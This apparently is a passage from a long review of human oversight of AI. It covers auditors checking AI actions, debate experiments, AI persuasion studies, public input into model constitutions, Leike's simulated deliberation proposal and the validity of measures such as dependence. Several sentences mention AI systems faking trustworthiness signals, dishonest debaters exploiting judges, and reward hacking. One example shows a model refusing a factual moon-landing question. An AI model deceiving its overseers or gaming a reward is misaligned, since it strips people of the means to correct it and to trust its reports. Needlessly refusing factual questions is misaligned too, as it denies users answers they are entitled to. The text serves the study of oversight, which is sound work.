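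The calculation overstates her chance of catching a harmful action because it assumes that she recognises every one she sees. If she recognises only half of them, her 18% chance falls to about 10%. She is also likely to get bored, since a harmful action appears in her sample only once every five days on average. AISI wants trials of ways to keep auditors alert when almost everything they see is fine, and of AI tools that help them. A second AI system could pick out the most suspicious actions for her to check, which would work well unless it missed the same things she does.

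*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) recommends clear rules for when an agent must stop and ask a person. But that person still has to understand what the agent has been doing, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes how hard it is to keep track of the large and varied stream of information an agent generates. It criticizes developers for measuring mostly speed, accuracy and throughput, and for treating oversight as a separate matter.

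Limited counterfactual reasoning is a problem because a supervisor has to compare what an AI system did with what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a system that schedules operations postpones one, and the patient recovers. The supervisor can't see whether the patient would have recovered sooner with the operation or died during it. AISI proposes letting raters question the system and studying which questions work best. The supervisor could ask which alternatives the system evaluated and what it predicted for each, but she would then depend on the system's own account. This is an argument for debate, where an opponent has a reason to mention the better option.

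Lack of expertise is the bottleneck that superintelligence would worsen most, and it led Leike to expect human feedback to fail. People often judge human experts by their tone or confidence, and AISI asks whether AI output has similar signs of trustworthiness. It might, but a system trained to display those signs could learn to fake them. AISI also proposes measuring whether raters with AI assistants ignore the help or follow it uncritically. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) adds that using AI can erode the expertise needed to oversee it, since people get less practice.

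Many scalable oversight methods try to get round this by breaking a hard question into easier ones. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) objects that these methods assume one person can judge each part correctly, even though experts may disagree about the parts too.

### What happened when people judged AI debates

The debate experiments of 2022 to 2024 seem to contradict each other. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises them. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates without full access to the information did not make judges more accurate on a set of reading questions. In 2023, Michael and colleagues gave the debaters a text that the judge couldn't see, and debate did better than consultancy. In consultancy, a single adviser argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong,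 and the judge asks questions. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges in a similar setting, and making the debaters more persuasive improved the results. But also in 2024, Kenton and colleagues removed the hidden text, and debate no longer consistently beat asking the judge directly.

Access to evidence explains much of this. If the debaters have read a story that the judge hasn't, they can tell her things that bear on the answer, and each has a reason to report what the other leaves out. If she already knows as much as they do, she has little to gain from listening. A 2026 study by Elasky and colleagues found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In 2019, Irving and Askell had already said that the debaters must know more than the judge for an experiment to be useful.

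More recent experiments test judges who already hold opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues recruited people with mainstream or sceptical beliefs about Covid-19 and asked them to judge factual claims before and after hearing from AI systems. With debate, the human judges were right 70.1% of the time. AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5%.

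Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with 507 human judges in all. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about 10 scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. Two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair, taking three turns each of at most 100 words. Each person judged only one debate, and about half began with a false belief about the general topic. For instance, someone who thinks supersonic aircraft have never existed will probably also give a wrong answer about American policy on them.

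The main results for human judges were:

| What the judges did | Right before | Right after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Questioned a single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| Read a debate and combined their answers by weighted voting | 45.8% | 65.3% | 0.028 |

A low p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce a change this large. So there is decent evidence that debate corrected some people's mistakes, but no evidence that a single adviser did.

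But 57.6% isn't high when guessing would get 50%. The percentages match 38 correct judges out of 92 before the debate and 53 out of 92 afterwards. If that was the sample, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, and the judges may have ended up no better than guessing. They also started about 10 points below the people who questioned a single adviser, so they had more room to improve. Carro and colleagues write that the benefit carried over to related questions, but a p-value of 1.0 doesn't support that claim. The weighted vote, in which some judges count for more than others, is more encouraging and fits AISI's proposals for pooling.

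The same researchers tested AI judges, collecting more than 75,000 decisions. When the models weren't prompted to hold particular beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. These models already knew most of the answers, so they had less to gain than people did. An AI judge can be more accurate than a person, as Rahman and colleagues also found, and still benefit less from debate.

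The effect of discussion among judges depended on who was on the panel. In panels of similar judges, a minority with the right answer gave way more often than a minority with the wrong one, even though the judges who were right had been more confident. In diverse panels, a minority with the wrong answer gave way more often. Anyone who lets raters talk before they vote should probably choose the group with some care.

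### When AI out-persuades experts

Debate needs judges who respond more to good arguments than to skilled persuasion, and AI has become very good at persuading people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 targets of persuasion. In the first, UK participants rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale, chatted by text with an AI system or a person who tried to change their mind, and then rated their agreement again.

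The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They helped choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI systems still shifted people's views 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Forty-three of the debaters then practised against the AI that had beaten them and studied what it would have said in their place, but they remained 4.1 points behind. In another experiment, the AI increased donations to Save the Children by more than three times as much as professional canvassers did, compared with a conversation about something else.

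Volume seems to explain much of the AI's advantage. The debaters wrote 54 words per message in about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and only tied with the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was inaccurate.

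This is a reason for human judges not to rely on a single AI adviser. It is a weaker objection to debate, because the opponent would be just as persuasive and would have a reason to point out false claims. But a liar can make many claims in the time an honest debater takes to refute one, and a judge who is impressed by quantity will favour the liar. Carro and colleagues' limit of 100 words a turn therefore looks sensible. The limit doesn't teach judges to spot falsehoods, though, and the slowed-down AI was still as persuasive as the coached debaters.

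When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. That may reassure people worried about elections, but it doesn't help with training, because developers record a rater's verdict right away and its effect on the model lasts.

The participants were survey volunteers who discussed political questions with strangers. Trained judges who answer factual questions and expect one side to lie may do better. Irving and Askell hoped to find or train "superjudges", like the amateur superforecasters who predicted better than many professionals in Philip Tetlock's forecasting project. Carro and colleagues found that people who were highly confident after a debate were more often right, so confidence could be one basis for selecting judges.

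### Do the results apply to superintelligence?

Irving and Askell argued that humans will stay the same as algorithms change. People who supervise a far more capable system will probably still have the biases that researchers measure today, and still be able to check only 200 actions. Irving and Askell also expected comparisons to hold for longer than absolute scores. One debate format may still beat another with advanced AI, even if its accuracy is no longer 58%.

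They thought that failed experiments might be easier to believe than successful ones, because alignment gets harder as systems get smarter. If people can't pick out the truth when today's debaters argue, they won't find it easier when the debaters are better at lying. This is mostly right, but smarter systems would also be better at arguing for the truth. The honest expert lost the computer science debate because they didn't see what the judge had misunderstood, and a more capable debater might have.

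Successes are harder to extend to superintelligence. The researchers in these experiments knew the right answers and could count the judges' mistakes, which nobody could do for questions that only a superintelligence can answer. The liars may also have been too weak, because Carro and colleagues told Claude which side to argue but did not train it to beat their judges. They cite a 2026 study by Wells and colleagues in which training debaters against a weaker AI judge raised accuracy in mathematics, though the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In another 2026 study, Kenton and colleagues found that debate training led to less reward hacking than a standard method that uses AI feedback. Reward hacking is when a system earns reward without doing what its designers wanted.

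Theorists have tried to improve on extrapolation with proofs. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* cites proofs that, under idealised assumptions, debate can favour the truth even against a much stronger opponent. Real judges don't meet these assumptions. Carro and colleagues cite theoretical work by Voudouris and colleagues showing that judges' systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries might reduce the risk. Researchers therefore still need to measure how people err.

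*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols of this kind in production. It also reports no known research on scaling human oversight to the volume of code and experiments that automated AI research produces.

A superintelligence might need to ask people what they want even if it needed nobody to check its facts. *Human-AI Complementarity*, a LessWrong post, argues that human values keep changing, and that an AI system is unlikely to work out what people want in completely new situations without consulting them. The post goes too far when it treats people as by definition more accurate than an AI about their own values, because people do misjudge what they will want. But even a system that predicted their wishes better than they could would have to get its evidence from them.

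## Turning public views into rules for a model

Before anyone can rate a model's answers, someone has to decide how the model should behave, including whether it should write a campaign leaflet or an erotic story. Technology companies mostly settle such questions by themselves. In his March 2023 proposal, Leike described how OpenAI employees wrote a content policy and trained the company's models to follow it. He warned that without a process that includes the rest of humanity, companies might settle these questions in whatever way makes the most money.

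Developers have since tried several such processes. In 2023 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about a thousand Americans to help write rules for a chatbot and then trained a model on the result. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), who describe the trial in *Collective Constitutional AI*, believe it produced the first language model trained on rules supplied collectively by the public. OpenAI announced ten $100,000 grants for similar experiments in *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), six weeks before it announced the superalignment team. In 2025 the company surveyed about a thousand people to revise its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave.

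The full process has six steps: choose some people, ask for their views, combine the answers, turn them into rules, train a model and check whether it behaves differently. Machine learning engineers know how to do the training, but the other steps belong mostly to other fields. At each of those steps, somebody makes a choice that affects the final rules.

### Choosing the people

Survey statisticians have spent decades learning how to choose a thousand people who resemble a whole country. Huang and colleagues used a survey company to recruit 1,002 US adults who matched the population by age, gender, income and region. They couldn't match it by race because the company's tools didn't track it. They also excluded anyone who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

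The filter may have biased the sample more than they assumed. They concluded that it wouldn't bias the sample too much because a Pew survey from March 2023 found that 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, but the other 42% hadn't heard of the best-known chatbot. Those people had no say in the rules, though a hospital or a landlord may use AI on them too.

The teams that won OpenAI's grants had similar trouble, according to its *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). Some found that people they recruited online were more optimistic about AI than others, and that optimists were also more enthusiastic about how AI models behave. Such people will probably judge a company's current rules more favorably than the wider public would. Most teams struggled to reach people with poor internet access. A team from Rappler, a Philippine news outlet, held some of its discussions in person, but speech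 recognition software had difficulty with Tagalog, Binisaya and Hiligaynon.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) surveyed people in 19 countries, with about a third of participants living in the United States. The group was wider than Anthropic's, but every participant had to be able to read English. Someone in Japan or Mexico who reads English comfortably is unlikely to be typical of the country.

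### Asking for their views

Political scientists and survey researchers have developed most of the methods for this step. Anthropic and its partner used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own for others to vote on. The researchers began with 21 examples to show people what a useful statement looked like, and seven of these drew on Anthropic's existing rules. Participants had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding any. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 per person.

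Moderators then cut the list to 275 statements by removing duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything that seemed irrelevant. They also rewrote clumsy statements where they could. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity", for example, because the chatbot had no way of reporting anything. This was reasonable in 2023, but an AI agent with an email account can report people to the police, so a public rule on when it should do so would now be useful.

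In its 2025 survey, OpenAI asked about particular cases instead. Participants ranked four possible responses to each of 5 to 20 chatbot requests and explained their choices, without reading the Model Spec. OpenAI had generated three of the responses to represent different opinions on how to answer, and the fourth came from its model GPT-4o. Most people can judge an answer in front of them more easily than they can foresee the effects of an abstract principle. Huang and colleagues later wrote that they could have given their own participants examples of a model's behaviour for this reason.

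OpenAI chose the cases, so participants couldn't raise a subject that the company had left out. On Polis, participants could at least write their own statements, though moderators decided which ones were relevant. Both trials asked only how a chatbot should respond, not whether the company should build a more powerful model or who should profit from it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this, and worry that their method could distract from the need for public input into a company's organisation and governance. *AI and democratic publics* makes a related complaint about AI companies, which have funded research that defines democracy in terms of deliberation and random selection. It grants that this research offers important insights into deliberation, but finds it limited as a complete model of democracy. Citizens who dislike a decision can also organise against it and vote out whoever made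 it, which survey participants can't do.

### Letting people talk to each other

Participants in these two trials did not discuss their views with one another, so the researchers collected first reactions. Small groups such as citizens' juries can learn about a subject and argue about it properly, but few people take part. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that referendums and online consultations reach many people but at little depth.

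Researchers at DeepMind have tried to get round this by using a language model as the mediator. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues collected people's written opinions on moral and political questions, such as whether to raise taxes on the rich. They trained one model to draft statements that a group might endorse and another to predict how much each member would like a draft. They then used a formula to combine these predictions and find the draft with the widest appeal. In one test they secretly left out some members' opinions, and those members were more likely to reject the result. This is decent evidence that the statements reflected what people had written and weren't bland enough to please anyone.

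In 2024 Tessler, Bakker and colleagues built on this work with a system they called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that legitimate rules come from free discussion among equals. Each member of a small group writes down an opinion. The machine drafts several group statements and picks the one it predicts the members will rank highest. The members criticise it, and the machine writes a revised version. The experiments involved 5,734 people. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the opinions within groups tended to move closer together.

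A 56% share is a modest lead, since 50% would mean no preference. The practical benefit is that software can mediate a thousand discussions at once, and no one could hire that many good mediators. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* considers whether such a system could ease the political scientist James Fishkin's trilemma, in which broad participation, serious discussion and political equality tend to undermine one another. But whoever drafts the group's statement can bias it, and the persuasion experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues give little reason to think that the members would notice.

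A statement from the Habermas Machine records what five or so people can accept. Someone still has to combine the views of many such groups and turn them into rules for a model.

### Combining the answers

Social choice theory, the part of economics and political science that studies collective decisions, offers many ways of combining votes. The simplest is to keep every statement that most people support, but then a large group can outvote a small one every time. Polis can instead score each statement by its support in every group:

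score = (1 + agreeing) / (2 + voting) for the first group, multiplied by the same fraction for each other group

Each fraction estimates the chance that a member of that group agrees with the statement. The added 1 and 2 keep a few votes from counting too much. If only one member votes, and agrees, the estimate is 67% instead of 100%. A pass counts as a vote, so it lowers the score as much as a disagreement does.

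Suppose 100 people vote on two statements, and their votes on other statements divide them into groups of 80 and 20:

| Statement | Agree in group of 80 | Agree in group of 20 | Agree overall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76 | 2 | 78% | 0.13 |
| B | 56 | 14 | 70% | 0.47 |

Statement A has the larger majority, but its score is only 77/82 × 3/22, or about 0.13, because hardly anyone in the small group supports it. Statement B scores 57/82 × 15/22, or about 0.47. With the same opinions, A wins under majority rule and B wins easily under the Polis score, so the choice of formula determines which statement wins.

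Huang and colleagues used this kind of score to select the public's rules. A computer mapped the participants in two dimensions according to their votes and found two clusters. (In their figure, the groups have 708 and 386 members, which is 92 more people than they say took part.) The researchers kept statements that scored at least 0.723. With two groups, a statement reaches that score with about 85% support in each, since 0.85 × 0.85 is roughly 0.72. Both A and B would have scored well below the cutoff.

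*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) praises the trial but objects that it involves a kind of majority rule. This is a little unfair, since the method requires 85% support on both sides of the main divide. But the method protects only those minorities that the computer identifies as a group. If 5% of participants share a religion but vote like everyone else on most subjects, they won't form a cluster, and the rest can overrule them on the one subject they care about. In one of OpenAI's grant projects, every session included a few people who felt strongly that an AI assistant should never refuse certain questions, and majority voting left them with outcomes they strongly disagreed with.

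The score also depends on the number of groups. A statement with 85% support in each of two groups scores 0.72. If the computer had divided the same people into four groups, each with 85% support, the statement would score 0.52 and fail.

Huang and colleagues arrived at the cut-off of 0.723 by matching the length of Anthropic's existing rules. They counted 95 separate ideas in those rules and took the public's highest-scoring statements until they also had 95 ideas. They didn't want to change the training algorithm, and thought it more likely to work on a set of rules of similar length. The length of the company's document, rather than any theory of fairness, therefore determined how much agreement a statement needed. The scores are also less precise than three decimal places suggest. If people had spread their votes evenly over the 275 statements, each would have received about 139 votes,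 with roughly 50 from the smaller group. At 85% support, the margin of error for 50 people is about 10 points either way, so chance probably decided whether some statements near the cut-off were included.

Participants mostly agreed with each other. They split about 87 to 13 on the typical statement, and Huang and colleagues hope that public participation could bridge partisan divides. OpenAI reports that every guideline one of its grant teams produced with US participants, including one on vaccine information, had over 72% support among Democrats, Independents and Republicans alike.

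However, people agree on a general statement more easily than on how to apply it. Almost everyone can support "AI should be respectful", including people who would disagree bitterly about whether a given joke is respectful. Connor, a researcher at Leiden University, argues that the developers of Polis have turned consensus from something people achieved by talking into a pattern for a computer to find, and that the platform produces "illusions of consensus". This criticism seems right about the vaguest statements, but it applies less to the vaccine guideline, which addressed a subject known to divide Americans.

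### From statements to training

Lawyers are familiar with the problem of turning broad agreement into usable rules. The researchers merged similar statements and rewrote each one as an instruction for comparing two responses, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

They needed this format for Constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic introduced in 2022. A language model picks which of two responses better fits a written principle, and engineers use these choices to train the chatbot. This replaces much of the human rating used in RLHF. The set of principles is called the constitution. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* favors this method over relying on raters alone, because anyone can read a constitution and argue about it, while the choices of thousands of raters are opaque.

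The public can read the principles, but it is harder to see how the model applies them. One of the public's principles favours clear and concise answers, and another disfavours information that the model isn't confident about. Suppose a patient asks whether a lump is dangerous. An answer that is honest about uncertainty needs many qualifications, most of which a concise answer would leave out. The constitution doesn't rank the two principles. Huang and colleagues included each principle independently and left such trade-offs to the model, so the public didn't decide how the principles were weighted. They also gave every principle the same standing, though people surely think that some matter more than others.

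One remedy is to ask the public about the trade-offs as well. A speech on the website of PDIS, a Taiwanese government office, describes an assembly held with OpenAI that used a tool called AllOurIdeas to rank competing values such as honesty and harmlessness. Such a ranking helps a little, but someone who ranks honesty first may still want a model to be gentle with a grieving widow.

More specific rules are another option. *C3AI* (2025) cites research by Kundu and colleagues in which a few general principles about the good of humanity produced a fairly harmless assistant, while specific principles gave finer control over its behaviour. But specific rules are longer, and people are less likely to agree on them. Courts deal with vague laws case by case, building on earlier decisions. One of OpenAI's grant teams borrowed this approach, using expert workshops to identify what matters in particular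 scenarios.

In 2025 OpenAI tried in two ways to infer the rules behind people's judgements of cases. In one, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes to the Model Spec. In the other, an AI system looked for cases where people disagreed with the Spec, proposed changes and tested whether they brought the Spec closer to people's judgements. The researcher noticed from one conversation that people would want a model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed, but a researcher can't read the answers of a million people. OpenAI lists among the study's limitations that it didn't ask the participants whether the proposed rules were what they had meant.

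### Did the model behave differently?

To test the effect of the public's constitution, Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in which constitution they used, the public's or Anthropic's. The two documents shared about half of their ideas. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid.

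The two models did about equally well on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. They differed most clearly on a test of social bias, whose questions leave out the information needed to answer them. For example, a question might mention a grandfather and his grandson and ask which of them couldn't work the phone. A biased model follows the stereotype and picks the grandfather. The public model had lower bias scores on all nine social dimensions in the test. The difference was comparatively large for disability, which fits the public's emphasis on accessibility.

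According to the abstract, the public model was equivalent to the standard one apart from its lower bias, but human raters found the standard model slightly more harmless. The gap was 22 points on the Elo scale used in chess, and was only just statistically significant. With a gap that size, raters would prefer the standard model in about 53 of 100 comparisons. The lower bias may therefore have come with a slight loss of harmlessness, or with none.

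Huang and colleagues also compared the models' answers to opinion polls with those of real Americans. The model with the American public's constitution was 2 to 3 percentage points less representative across the whole political spectrum. The researchers think this is because it more often declined to give political opinions. If so, the result fits what the public asked for, because people said they wanted an impartial chatbot, and an impartial chatbot doesn't answer polls like a person. A company that had simply trained its model to imitate public opinion would have gone against that request.

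The same model was more forthcoming on factual controversies. When the researchers asked both models whether the moon landing was fake, the public model explained at length why scientists think it was real, while the standard model refused to answer.

These differences are in the expected direction, but they don't show that the model followed its constitution. Huang and colleagues say they had no direct measure of this, and *C3AI* noted in 2025 that no one had yet investigated how closely such a model follows any specific principle. Both models also trained on the same set of harmful prompts, which gave a principle about, say, clear explanations little chance to affect the training. Huang and colleagues trained only one model on each constitution, and a second pair with different random starting conditions would have helped show how much of the gap was due to chance.

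### Who has the last word

OpenAI found in 2025 that people agreed with its Model Spec about 80% of the time. The company had people rank four responses, had an AI system, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same responses according to the Spec, and compared the rankings. Agreement was high on honesty and fairness. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

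The 80% is hard to interpret. If OpenAI measured agreement on pairs of responses, as its list of limitations seems to suggest, random guessing would score 50%. OpenAI also acknowledges that GPT-5 Thinking had already learned from data about human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that earlier training rather than the Spec. Having the model rank the responses again without the Spec would help test this.

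LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that, in response to the disagreements, OpenAI clarified its rules to allow political content for a broad or unspecified audience, whatever the topic. Participants gave substantial support to political content tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI refused to allow it because of the risk of large-scale individual targeting. They also supported erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI postponed until it had done more research and product work.

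The refusal on political targeting is easy to defend. Participants judged each request by itself, and someone who approves of a persuasive letter to one voter hasn't necessarily thought about ten million such letters. As in the clinic example, an individual's wishes can differ from society's, and a survey of individual cases can't resolve that difference. OpenAI said more consequential changes would need more deliberation and expert input.

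But the company decided which of the public's wishes to follow, and it said it would be less likely to adopt changes to the higher levels of its rules. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes collective alignment as one of the mechanisms that help "keep humanity in control" of how AI behaves, but the 2025 survey gave people something closer to an advisory role. People would have more influence if a company promised in advance to adopt any rule with, say, 85% support across groups, or to explain publicly why it hadn't.

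### Leike's simulated public

A model has to decide what its constitution means in millions of particular cases, even if the constitution is perfect. Leike pointed out that a democratic process can write the constitution but can't judge every example that engineers use to train a model on it. A reasonably representative citizens' panel costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and takes weeks or months. At $200,000 each, panels on a million questions would cost $200 billion.

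His proposal was to record real people deliberating and then train a language model to imitate them:

1. Collect questions that involve values, such as how a chatbot should answer a controversial request.
2. Pay people from varied backgrounds to deliberate on them. AI assistants supply the facts, so that people can concentrate on the values. Each participant also writes a page or two about the experiences and beliefs that shape their views.
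3. Train a language model to predict what each person says, given their background.
4. Put a new question to many copies of the model, each with a different background, let them deliberate, and combine their conclusions.

Leike preferred written backgrounds to demographic labels because people of the same age, sex and race often disagree. He imagined that users could object to any ChatGPT answer by pressing a button next to it. This would start a simulated panel, whose discussion the user could read or join. If the panel disagreed with the answer, the case could go to human reviewers and then be used in training.

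The panel still needs a way to decide. Leike suggests that members could discuss a question until they reach a compromise, or hold either an ordinary ranked vote or a quadratic vote. In quadratic voting, a member spends *n*² credits to cast *n* votes on a question. Someone with 100 credits could cast one vote on each of 100 questions or ten votes on a single question. If nine people mildly oppose a proposal and spend one credit each, one person who strongly supports it can outvote them by spending 100 credits on ten votes. Quadratic voting is hard to run with real people because they have an incentive to buy and sell votes, but simulated voters can't trade unless the programmer lets them.

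To check the simulation's accuracy, researchers could ask participants to rate how faithfully the model represents them. How well the model predicts people's exact words is a poor measure, because their phrasing doesn't matter much. The best test is to run a real panel on the same question and compare the results, but it is also the most expensive, so researchers could only do it occasionally.

The plan's main weakness is that the simulation is hard to check where it is most useful, on questions that no real panel has considered. Leike says it could even represent people who don't exist, such as an Asian trans man born in 1950s Sweden who likes Greg Egan's novels, but there would be nobody to ask whether it had represented him correctly. Leike accepts that a model may do badly on very unusual views, and that language models pick up harmful stereotypes from their training data. He therefore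 wants researchers to keep checking some of the results against real people.

He acknowledges other faults too. Most people would never take part, and would have to trust a complicated technology they don't understand. People can read a simulated panel's discussion to see why it made a bad decision, but they can't hold anyone responsible. And a democratic process can produce silly results, as when the British public voted to name a polar research ship *Boaty McBoatface*.

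Lazar, who argued for a sociotechnical approach to safety, and Manuali object to this sort of use on principle. In *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024), they argue that language models should be kept well away from formal democratic decisions, because parts of the democratic process are valuable in themselves, not only for the decisions they produce. For example, a voter may object to not casting her own vote even if a computer predicted it correctly.

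Leike would agree about important decisions, which he thinks should always involve people. He meant the simulation as a cheap approximation for the many small decisions that no human panel will ever consider, and that a company's employees or the model itself would otherwise make. A simulated panel whose discussions anyone can read looks like an improvement on that. Small decisions add up, though. Whether a chatbot softens one answer about immigration hardly matters, but the same choice repeated in a hundred million conversations could matter more than some laws do.

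Public views also change, but a model trained on them preserves the views people held when researchers recorded them. Many of OpenAI's grant teams found that opinions changed often, sometimes from day to day. Participants in one project seem to have recognized this problem, since an average of 85% supported a clause that called for regular updates to the policy as new issues arise and AI becomes more capable.

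Leike's subtitle refers to *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), in which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made the more ambitious proposal that an AI system should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. Leike's simulation would instead represent people as they are now. When they change their minds, researchers would have to record new deliberations, so the model's moral progress could be no faster than society's.

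A simulation of present-day people may be too limited for the decisions a superintelligence would face. Someone who has never thought about whether to allow copies of a human mind won't have a settled view for the model to learn. Leike considers making the simulated people more intelligent, but notes that education tends to change real people's values, so a more intelligent copy might no longer represent the original. He suggests that in the long run, an AI system could replace each simulated person, one much smarter than the person it represents and closely aligned with them. That would reduce the problem of representing society to aligning one very capable AI system with one person, which the superalignment team had set out to do.

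## Turning a social concern into something that can be tested

A company can write into a model's constitution that the model shouldn't make people dependent on it. An engineer comparing two trained versions of the model then needs someone to design a test of which one follows that rule better, because the usage logs don't record dependence. If the test is poor, the social expert's advice will have no effect on the model, or the wrong effect.

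Social scientists call dependence a construct, meaning a concept that nobody can observe directly. Researchers infer it from observable indicators, such as how someone copes for a day without the assistant. A measurement is valid if it reflects the construct it is meant to measure. Accuracy doesn't guarantee validity, since a bathroom scale that is accurate to the gram can still be a poor measure of health.

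### From a word to a number

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluating generative AI is a social science measurement problem. Social scientists have spent more than fifty years measuring abstract and disputed things such as ideology and media bias, and Wallach and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft Research, think that AI researchers should borrow their methods. They adapt a framework with four levels:

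1. The background concept is everything people might mean by a word.
2. The systematised concept is one explicit definition, with a list of indicators and a rule for combining them.
3. The instruments are the practical tools, such as questionnaires, instructions for human labellers or software that counts things.
4. The measurements are the resulting numbers.

The main example is text that demeans social groups. A team might choose to cover women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. It takes patterns from research on language, such as comparing a group to animals or to a disease. Each pattern is an indicator, and the team adds up their occurrences. It must also decide who will count them. Sociolinguists know the patterns best, members of the groups may notice things that outsiders miss, and online workers are cheapest.

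Wallach and colleagues complain that machine learning researchers often jump from the first level to the third. Two widely used tests of stereotyping, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, define a stereotype only in general terms and leave online workers to interpret it, so some workers will count a true generalisation about a group as a stereotype and others won't. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) cites a similar failure, in which a measure of harmful stereotyping included the word pair "Norwegian" and "salmon".

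An explicit definition also lets more people take part. Many disabled people could look at the list of patterns and point out that it misses people calling them "inspirational", though few will want to read the code that adds up the scores. Wallach and colleagues think conversations with outside experts help most when a team defines the concept and when it checks the results. Their position paper offers arguments and examples, but no trial showing that teams using the framework built better tests. The steps still look sensible, and a team that already has a clear definition loses little by writing it down.

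### Two definitions of unhealthy dependence

Suppose a psychologist warns that an AI assistant may create unhealthy dependence. This could reasonably mean that people lose the ability to do things they could do before, or that they use the assistant more than they want to and can't stop.

To test both, researchers could randomly assign 900 office workers to model A, model B or no assistant for six months. Model A hands over finished drafts and says little else. Model B asks questions, offers hints and is good company. At the end, everyone takes a writing test without help and says whether they tried to cut back and failed. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

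| Indicator | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in unaided writing score, compared with no assistant | 12 points | 2 points |
| Users who tried to cut back and failed | 5% | 15% |

Model A is worse by the first definition, and model B is worse by the second. Testing more people would make both numbers more precise but wouldn't settle which model creates more dependence. Combining the indicators doesn't help much either, because both models score 17 if the researchers simply add the two numbers, so the slightest change in the weights decides the ranking. The psychologist and the engineer have to agree on what they are worried about before the trial starts, or someone will be tempted to choose the definition that favours the model they already wanted to release.

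Wallach and colleagues list seven kinds of evidence about whether a measurement is valid. For the dependence test, they would lead to questions like these:

| Kind of validity | What it asks | A question about the dependence test |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Does it look reasonable? | Would a teacher or a regular user recognise this as dependence? |
| Content | Does it cover the important parts of the concept and nothing else? | Does it miss people who no longer ask their friends for advice? |
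| Convergent | Does it agree with trusted measures of similar things? | Do high scorers also score high on an established questionnaire about compulsive use? |
| Discriminant | Does it differ from measures of other things? | Can it distinguish dependence from usefulness? |
| Hypothesis | Does it confirm what researchers already know? | Do people who keep practising a skill lose less of it? |
| Predictive | Does it predict related events? | Do high scorers make more mistakes when the service goes down? |
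| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Could a company improve its score by making the assistant less helpful? |

The question about usefulness is hard because someone can rely heavily on an AI tool without using it in an unhealthy way. One participant in Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* can't speak and uses an AI tool to talk to friends. Losing it would badly disrupt his life, but few people would call his use unhealthy.

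For a series called the Anthropic Public Record, Anthropic (2026) surveyed 51,993 Americans through the polling company YouGov and weighted the answers to match the population. About 56% were at least somewhat worried that AI would leave people unable to think for themselves. Only about a fifth of these worried people expected to feel significant disruption if AI became unavailable tomorrow, compared with about a third of those who weren't worried. Which group has the bigger problem therefore depends on whether the indicator is worry or expected disruption.

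Anthropic concludes that dependence is so far "a mostly anticipatory fear". That follows only if disruption is a good indicator of losing the ability to think. Disruption may mostly reflect how much people use AI, since people who use AI at work every day were also less worried than people who never do (46% versus 62%). An accountant who would miss a quick way to format spreadsheets can still think, and a student who can no longer plan an essay might not notice the loss until an exam.

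### What engineers leave out

Every test has to leave out some details of the real world. Computer scientists call this abstraction, and they value it because a program that ignores local details can be used in many places. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) describes five traps that abstraction creates for attempts to make machine learning fair. Many of its examples concern software that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial.

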